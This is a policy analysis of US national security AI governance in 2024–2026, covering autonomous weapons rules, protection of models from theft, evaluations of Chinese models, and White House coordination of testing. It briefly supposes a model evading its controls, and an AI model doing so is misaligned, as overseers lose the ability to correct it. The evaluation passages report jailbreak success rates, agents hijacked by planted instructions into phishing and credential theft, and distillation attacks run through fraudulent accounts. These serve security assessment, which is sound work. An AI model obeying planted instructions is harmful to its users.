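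A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That claim goes further than the directive's 2023 wording, which does not require a person in the loop for each attack. The Arms Control Association notes that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" of judgement has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) sees a similar problem with the term "autonomous weapons" and argues for updating the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

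Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. His argument is persuasive about malfunctions, because soldiers do not want weapons that fail. It is weaker about how much to delegate, because even with a perfectly reliable weapon, a person may no longer make the decision. Horowitz did think Congress could help by putting the human role into law.

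The revision matters more because the Pentagon wants many more autonomous systems. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgement or testing.

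### What was due by October

NSPM-11 called for several further documents in the autumn. The table lists those that matter most for risk.

| Due in 2026 | Document | Who had to produce it | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Updated weapons directive | Secretary of War | Probably, since the 2023 version is public |
| September 3 | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems | Not stated |
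| September 3 | Classified annex | Not stated | No |
| October 3 | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | Yes, after White House review |
| October 3 | Standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | Where appropriate |

The Defense Department had apparently not announced an updated weapons directive by early December, though it could have issued one without publicity. If it has not issued one, the 2023 version presumably still applies, because it is older than NSM-25 and the rescission did not cover it. It is unclear whether officials finished the other documents on time.

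A late governance policy would also delay agencies' updates to their own rules, which are supposed to come after the new guidance. Until then, an agency without detailed rules of its own has only existing law and the four pillars to guide it.

The joint strategy may also be narrower than its name suggests. Its stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of the country's most critical AI systems, and it must set baseline security practices. That would help keep an enemy from tampering with a model, but it would not necessarily help an agency decide whether the model is suitable for choosing targets. The test methods could be more useful for that if they measure a system's effect on people's decisions as well as its accuracy.

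The Pentagon did issue one AI policy at about this time. Its rules on AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). They govern how the department produces software, so they do not replace the need for a policy on weapons or intelligence work.

### Did the 2024 rules slow the military down?

The administration argues that NSM-25 slowed adoption, imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The fullest public version of this argument is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

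The framework may have slowed adoption. Written assessments, independent reviews and yearly lists take staff time, and a cautious official might avoid a useful system to escape the paperwork. The framework also required chief AI officers to "promote equity and inclusion", which is probably part of what the White House meant by ideological mandates. But the White House did not name any system that the rules had delayed in the memorandum or the fact sheet.

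The military also adopted AI quickly while NSM-25 was formally in force. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the same fact sheet. It had used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran before Trump rescinded the rules. This suggests that the rules did not have to be rescinded for the military to adopt AI rapidly. It doesn't prove that the framework was harmless, because agencies may have moved fast by paying little attention to it.

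The claim about single suppliers is harder to reconcile with Biden's memorandum. Section 4.1 of NSM-25 called for simpler buying rules, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete, and for government access to a wide range of AI systems. The military may still have become too dependent on one supplier, but the White House has not explained how NSM-25 caused this. The May agreements addressed the problem before NSPM-11 was issued.

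Critics of the change worry that speed will come at the expense of human judgement. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. The framework's text also supports a broader criticism, that the rescission replaced specific protections with general principles. How much each lost protection matters depends on what other rules remain. Discrimination that was unlawful before June 2026 is still unlawful. But the framework's rule on casualty estimates went beyond a general duty to obey the law, because it specified what an agency had to do before relying on a particular kind of tool.

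A written rule may not change what an agency does. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS reports that the strike brought scrutiny to the military's use of AI, but does not report that a model caused the error. The framework, which was still formally in force, required agencies to check their data and guard against overreliance on AI. If a model contributed, either the department had not followed those safeguards or they were not enough.

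### What Congress has required

Congress gave the Defense Department several duties concerning advanced AI in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. These duties do not depend on either president's memorandum.

Section 1533 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) requires a team to assess the department's AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the team must write a framework that covers performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI. The team has until 2028 to assess major systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. In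 the meantime, the department can use models that the team has not examined. Section 1534 provides for isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI.

Section 1535 required the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must study where AI is heading, its risks and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the committee's subjects would include artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. LawAI also lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons as one of the act's notable provisions.

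Congress may go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its version of the next defence act. The Arms Control Association reports that operators would have to be able to supervise such systems, intervene and shut them down. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its operational testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

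The bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. As a statute, that ban would be harder to remove than Biden's rule, but it is narrower in one respect, because Biden's rule also protected the human role in informing the president's decision and carrying it out. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

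The rules have stalled along with the rest of the bill. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 to 212 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). By mid-October, only the committee had approved the Senate version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress had apparently not passed a final version by early December.

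## Protecting models from theft and watching foreign projects

If a foreign government steals a model, the developer's safeguards may no longer restrain whoever uses it. Biden and Trump gave agencies more similar instructions on this danger than on any other frontier risk. Both treated American AI as a target for theft by foreign states and relied heavily on the intelligence agencies. The main change is that the 2025 Action Plan included the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, among the agencies that work with the companies, while NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, does not.

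### Why theft matters

Someone who copies only a model's weights can run it without the developer's separate filters and train it to stop refusing requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, notes that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust these are. The same is true of a stolen model, and its developer also cannot see what the thief does with it or cut off the thief's access.

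In that case, testing the version with safeguards before release would have achieved little. Tests of the version without safeguards would still be useful if somebody had noticed the theft, because the government could use them to estimate what the thief could now do.

### What agencies had to do

The White House judged in section 3.2 of NSM-25 that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American advances in AI. It gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Security Council staff until January 22, 2025, to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies better detect foreign threats to AI developers and related industries such as chip design. ODNI had until April 22 to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise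 them. A critical point might be a factory that makes most of the world's supply of one component. Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security had to help with the list and then take appropriate steps to reduce the risks.

NSM-25 gave a third duty to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Where appropriate, the committee had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to AI training techniques or "critical technical artifacts". NSM-25 defines these artifacts as information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate, obtain or use a model's abilities. They include model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. The definition allows for other artifacts in future, which is sensible because developers may change how they build models.

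The duty matters because a buyer can legally acquire secrets that a spy would have to steal. But the committee only had to "consider" such access, and because it reviews investments, it could not stop hackers or disloyal employees.

NSM-25 did not assign any agency to help developers guard their model weights, although it was government policy to assist private organisations "as necessary". The Action Plan recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work from hackers, insiders and other threats. The table compares the public texts.

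| Job | NSM-25, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help developers protect their models | General policy; no agency named | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, by October 3, 2026 |
| Find weak points in the supply chain | ODNI, with five departments | Keep adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure; no agency named | No specific task |
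| Review foreign investment in AI | Committee on Foreign Investment | None | None |
| Collect intelligence | ODNI and National Security Council staff review priorities for threats to American AI | Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP, on foreign frontier projects | Director of National Intelligence, on foreign AI technology, uses and policies |
| Test foreign models | None | CAISI | None |

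The Action Plan also has more on chips than the public text of NSM-25. The plan recommended exploring ways to verify where advanced AI chips are, and it recommended a new effort by Commerce and intelligence officials to enforce export controls. Chips matter even after a theft, because a thief with the weights of a large model still needs powerful computers to run it for many users. The plan also called for new technical standards to help data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Commercial developers could use the same standards, though the plan does not ask them to.

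Intelligence collection shifted somewhat from defending American AI towards observing foreign AI. The review in NSM-25 covered foreign threats to American AI, although the classified annex covered adversaries' use of the technology. The Action Plan asked agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 widened the subject again, to foreign AI technology of all kinds, its uses, and foreign governments' AI policies, where these threaten the United States. The Secretary of State must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

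The public cannot easily tell how much of this work agencies did. ODNI did not have to publish its supply chain list, which is reasonable because the list could have helped a saboteur.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it without permission, because the competitor can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

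Neither NSM-25 nor the Action Plan mentions distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A large collection of a model's answers might count as a critical technical artifact, but the examples in NSM-25 are weights, training data and code. The measures that protect weights, such as secure data centres and staff vetting, do little to prevent distillation, because someone distilling a model can send it questions through the same service as ordinary customers.

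The issue reached the White House in early 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many accounts may not have looked unusual on their own. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month, according to The Next Web. Both companies compete with the developers they accused, but they are also the ones with access to the account records.

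On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extract American models' abilities (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). The administration promised to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. Six weeks later, Trump included protection from "malicious distillation attacks" in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, very probably because of the accusations and the April memorandum.

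Congress was moving in the same direction. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of these attacks and a published list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) described the bill as bipartisan, which is further evidence that the parties disagree less about protecting American models than about regulating them.

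IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that Kratsios's memorandum needs specific ways to hold attackers accountable and a policy on the link between distillation and advanced chips. Distillation depends on chips because a developer that has collected millions of answers still needs computing power to train on them. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Such unease may well be part of the motive, but it doesn't answer the accusation about the fraudulent accounts.

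### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Action Plan directed CAISI to assess the abilities and security of adversaries' AI systems. It also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI published at least five evaluations in the following year.

| Published | Chinese model | American models compared | Main result |
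|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 12, 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Solved 56% of tasks on a software test, against 67% for Opus 4 |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
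| July 8, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 |

The first evaluation had the worst security results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. These weaknesses matter to any American company that builds a product on DeepSeek.

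CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship varied by language. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of the problem.

To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind, CAISI (2026) used a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model's chance of solving a task is

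p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>δ−θ</sup>)

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore be expected to succeed about 93% of the time. The estimate of eight months comes from comparing DeepSeek with older American models. Its closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

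DeepSeek's own report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, so it has an obvious incentive to emphasise results that show a wide gap, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had announced the first evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly.

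Committing to tests in advance is a good answer to concerns about selection, and CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. But advance commitment does not settle how to weight the tests. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting would give a different lag. Some tests are also secret, which stops developers from training on the questions but means outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair.

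The safeguards comparison has another weakness. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, but tested the American models with their companies' filters on. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but less so for a Z.ai customer.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The Decoder reported in May that CAISI thought it was widening. Two months later, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber ability. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China's lag at 3 to 12 months. All these estimates compare released models, so they would miss anything a Chinese or American developer was keeping to itself, which is one reason the government also needs secret intelligence.

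The same think tank wants Commerce to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. The fastest of the five evaluations took a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The British and American institutes based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they ran. A 72-hour limit would leave little time to work around such problems.

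These reports also contain some of the few results the government has published on American models. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing attack code, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Both July reports came out after the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports, so officials may have exempted reports on Chinese models until the centre stopped publishing altogether.

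### Who deals with the companies

Under NSM-25, AISI was the main contact for developers on testing, and no agency had the job of helping them prevent theft. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was the main contact on testing and shared the job of helping developers prevent theft. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gives the work on theft to the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who acts through the agency's AI Security Center. They must consult the president's science adviser but need not consult Commerce or Homeland Security.

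These agencies can offer help that CAISI cannot. The partnerships may include secret threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, better security for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The move is reasonable as protection against spies, because the NSA knows far more than CAISI, a small testing centre, about how foreign governments break into computers.

It also separates two kinds of work that depend on each other. CAISI's successor, CAISSI, receives unreleased models from developers, sometimes without safeguards, so it may learn before anyone else that a model would be especially dangerous if stolen. The agencies responsible for protecting that model need to know this, but NSPM-11 does not require CAISSI to tell them, though it does direct agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable".

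Participation is voluntary, so a developer could turn down the government's help and keep poor security. The agencies had until October 3, 2026 to develop the partnerships but did not have to announce them, so it is unclear which companies have joined.

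## Who coordinates the agencies and reports to the president

When several agencies test AI models, somebody has to see all the results, settle disputes and tell the president when a risk is serious. Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model is unusually good at breaking into computers, CAISI finds that its safeguards are weak, and the Treasury wants banks to have it early so they can repair their systems. Each agency may be right about its own part of the problem, but none can overrule the others.

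Under NSM-25, nearly every report on AI risk went to the national security adviser. Under Trump, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director have taken over much of the coordination, some of it assigned in presidential documents and some arranged informally. In October 2026 Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, without specifying its powers.

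### The reporting cycle in NSM-25

The national security adviser should have had the fullest view of the government's work. AISI and the Energy Department had to send the president yearly reports on test results through the adviser. AISI also had to give the adviser feedback from its first tests, and agencies had to send the adviser their plan for classified biological and chemical tests and yearly lists of their high-impact uses of AI. At least once a year, the adviser had to hold a meeting to make departments' rules on using AI more consistent.

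In section 6, the White House also required seven bodies to report to the president on their assigned tasks every year for at least five years, starting by July 21, 2025, and to include a plan for further action. The seven were the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the US mission to the United Nations, and USAID, the foreign aid agency. The CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies also had to write reports, which ODNI had to attach to its own in full. This was a useful precaution because it prevented ODNI from leaving out awkward passages by summarising the agencies' reports.

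The choice of the seven agencies is odd. Homeland Security had continuing duties on biological and chemical tests and on critical infrastructure, but it did not have to report on them. USAID had to report, although its only task in the public text was to help the State Department write a strategy on international AI norms.

A yearly report is also a slow way to warn the president about a dangerous model. The memorandum made AISI the channel for warning developers about such a model, but it included no similar instruction for warning the president. An alarmed official could have called the national security adviser's staff anyway, but the memorandum set no standard for how bad a result had to be before the president was told.

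It is unclear whether agencies delivered any of these reports. They did not have to publish or announce them, and a report that covered the classified annex could not have been fully public. NSPM-11, which ended the reporting cycle after only one round had come due, does not mention that any were received. The arrangement was already awkward by July 2025. The administration had largely dismantled USAID, and Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and national security adviser, so he would have both submitted the State Department's report and passed it on to the president.

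### A coordination group without Commerce

Section 6 also created an AI National Security Coordination Group, which had to form by December 8, 2024. Its named members were the chief AI officers of 11 bodies:

- the State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments
- the Office of Management and Budget (OMB)
- ODNI, the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

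The chief AI officers of Defense and ODNI were co-chairs. Commerce, the lead for civilian testing, is not on the list of members, though the chief AI officer of any agency on the Committee on National Security Systems could join as a full member.

Leaving Commerce off the list makes more sense given the group's job, which was to harmonise policies on AI in national security systems. Members were to consider shared training, common buying practices and ways for agencies to exchange data. The group could have helped the Army and the CIA agree on how to approve the same chatbot, but it was not set up to settle a disagreement between the NSA and AISI about whether a company's next model was dangerous.

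The memorandum did not name anyone to settle that kind of dispute. Such disputes would presumably have gone to the committees of the National Security Council, where senior officials from the departments normally work out their disagreements. One of these committees, the Deputies Committee, had to approve the framework for the government's own use of AI and review it periodically.

The group had to send the national security adviser a joint report by October 24, 2025, and every year after that. The report had to cover the "consolidation and interoperability" of agencies' AI systems, so even a thorough one might not have mentioned a dangerous commercial model.

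### Steering from the White House

The Action Plan names no coordinator for frontier risk and sets no schedule for reporting. It does recommend making a council of agencies' chief AI officers the main venue for coordinating the government's adoption of AI. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan, but it does not make them responsible for bringing together the agencies' test results.

By June 2026 the science adviser had replaced the national security adviser as the official with the widest role on paper. NSPM-11 gives the science adviser a part in seven tasks and the national security adviser a part in three. NSM-25 gave the science adviser's office a part in only two, both about biological and chemical research. Under NSPM-11, the science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the standard methods for testing AI in national security before agencies publish them. They also review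 the joint strategy on AI risk, along with the national security adviser and the head of OMB.

Executive Order 14409 gave the cyber director a similar position. It included him in the plans for the vulnerability clearinghouse, civilian agencies' cyber defences, grants for finding software flaws, and the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models.

These are mostly rights to give advice or review a document. They let the two officials see much of the work, but neither text requires anyone to report regularly to the president on dangerous models. NSPM-11 leaves "reporting requirements" to a later policy on AI in the government's own national security systems.

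Some of the influence on AI policy came from outside any formal process. Sacks had already left his post as AI adviser when he called the president before the cancelled May signing that Frazier and Rozenshtein describe, so job titles didn't reliably show who had influence. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the administration's AI team as "taking shape on the fly" and cited departures among key White House officials.

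Critics with quite different politics objected to this way of working. In July Frazier, who is also at the libertarian Cato Institute, said that CAISI and CISA had been "sidelined" and underfunded, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, called the result ad hoc governance, in which the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export controls. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, said the government should settle "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse". Third Way wants mandatory testing, which Cato would be unlikely to support, so their agreement that the process was too improvised carries some weight.

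### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He also gave the science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

The order probably prompted Commerce to rename CAISI as CAISSI, though it is unclear who chose the new name or exactly when it took effect. Reuters was using it by October 12. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The actual name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, puts innovation before standards. The new order could reflect priorities or just be a way to keep the acronym familiar.

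The change in management matters more than the change of name, and it began earlier. According to the same Reuters story, which relays a report by the news site The Information, Commerce Secretary Lutnick asked science adviser Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, both White House officials, to help manage the centre about six months before, in roughly April. In April, the administration also hired and fired a director of the centre within days, and Anthropic announced Mythos. The centre had suddenly become more important while it had no settled leader, so Lutnick had good reason to ask for help.

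In October the White House planned to go further and bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The account of Lutnick's invitation, which suggests that he asked for the arrangement, came from a senior Commerce official. Both sources were anonymous and had their own side to defend, but both described control moving to the White House.

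On November 8 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News, relied on two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. This arrangement is probably the October plan or part of it, though the word "informally" suggests that the staff still formally belonged to Commerce. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

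Members of Congress were asking about the centre's missing reports in August, so the October plan cannot be why it stopped publishing its research. Kratsios and Cairncross may have been helping to manage the centre by then, so one of them could have made the decision, but the timing alone does not prove that either did.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the renaming order. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the accord is separate from the order. The companies' promises therefore lack even the limited force of a presidential order. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to defend working with AI companies instead of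 regulating them.

The accord adds the findings of the companies' own teams and their outside reviewers to those a coordinator has to track. If a reviewer found that a model was evading its controls, the company's directors would hear about it. As far as the public record shows, the company would decide whether to tell any government official.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. He was new to the intelligence job, having had his Senate confirmation hearing on July 15. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members.

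The force's stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts and protect and improve American lives. The Associated Press reported that it is to consult outside groups, including operators of critical infrastructure. Trump did not list reading test results or warning the president about a dangerous model among its duties, though both would fit within "coordinate" and "protect". He outlined no specific actions or oversight, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

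The legal basis is also unclear. By November 8 the White House was saying that Trump had formally established the force. That suggests he signed something, but the statement, as the Associated Press reported it, did not identify an executive order, a memorandum or a statute. The force can meet and give advice without a statute, because a president can ask his own officials to work together. It would need money from Congress to hire its own staff, and a direction from the president to make Commerce hand over a test result.

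The group's members keep the considerable powers of their own offices. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Bessent's department shares responsibility for the framework on early access to models. Clayton can see secret test results that a civilian coordinator might not. But his office exists mainly to understand foreign threats, and many of the dangers government testers look for are in American products. Public accounts do not explain how his role relates to those of Kratsios and Cairncross, who are closer to the testing.

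The table shows who has had each part of the coordinator's job.

| Job | NSM-25 | Action Plan | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See all test results | AISI, within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules | Nobody named | Nobody named in a public text |
| Settle disputes about commercial models | Nobody named | Nobody named | Possibly the Super Intelligence Force |
| Tell the president about dangerous models | AISI and Energy, yearly, through the national security adviser | Nobody named | Nobody named in a public text |
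| Account for the work done | Seven bodies, yearly | Nobody named | Nobody named in a public text |

### Central control and independent testers

The officials argue that central control avoids confusion, and events in the summer of 2026 partly support them. Commerce's export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline ten days after the White House had denied overseeing all new models, and the August framework reportedly puts no single office in charge of reviews. An official with the president's backing could settle in a day what several departments might argue about for weeks, which would use up much of the 30 days available to examine a model. The argument is weaker if the White House caused the inconsistency, as Third Way's account implies.

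Supporters of the move also hope it will bring the centre prominence and money. A warning about a dangerous model is probably more likely to reach Trump from a White House official than from a small unit inside NIST.

Critics worry that officials will alter or suppress warnings that are unwelcome at the White House. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The concern is reasonable even if everyone involved is honest, because Kratsios helped write a plan for American dominance in AI, and an official with that goal has a motive to doubt a result that would delay an American release.

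Lutnick has much the same motive, since his department promotes American industry, so moving the centre's leaders away from him reduces its independence less than it might seem. Biden's NSM-25 already required AISI to send its findings to the White House, but Commerce managed AISI's staff. Under the 2026 arrangement, the officials who receive the findings also help manage the people who produce them, so they can more easily discourage an unwelcome test before it starts.

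The arrangement is informal and no public document describes it, so outsiders cannot know whether Kratsios and Cairncross may edit a report or only read it. A tester who objected to a change would have no written rule to cite.

Publishing test results would answer much of the criticism, whoever manages the centre. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. Like CAISI, that agency belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss, but anyone can look at its results and notice if they seem too generous. The comparison is limited because some AI results have to stay secret.

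Sending secret results to more than one office would make it harder for any one of them to suppress a warning. AEI suggests connecting the centre directly to the national security agencies that have to act on its findings. Congress could also require a regular report to its own committees, classified where necessary, as it has already required a report from the military's AI Futures Steering Committee.
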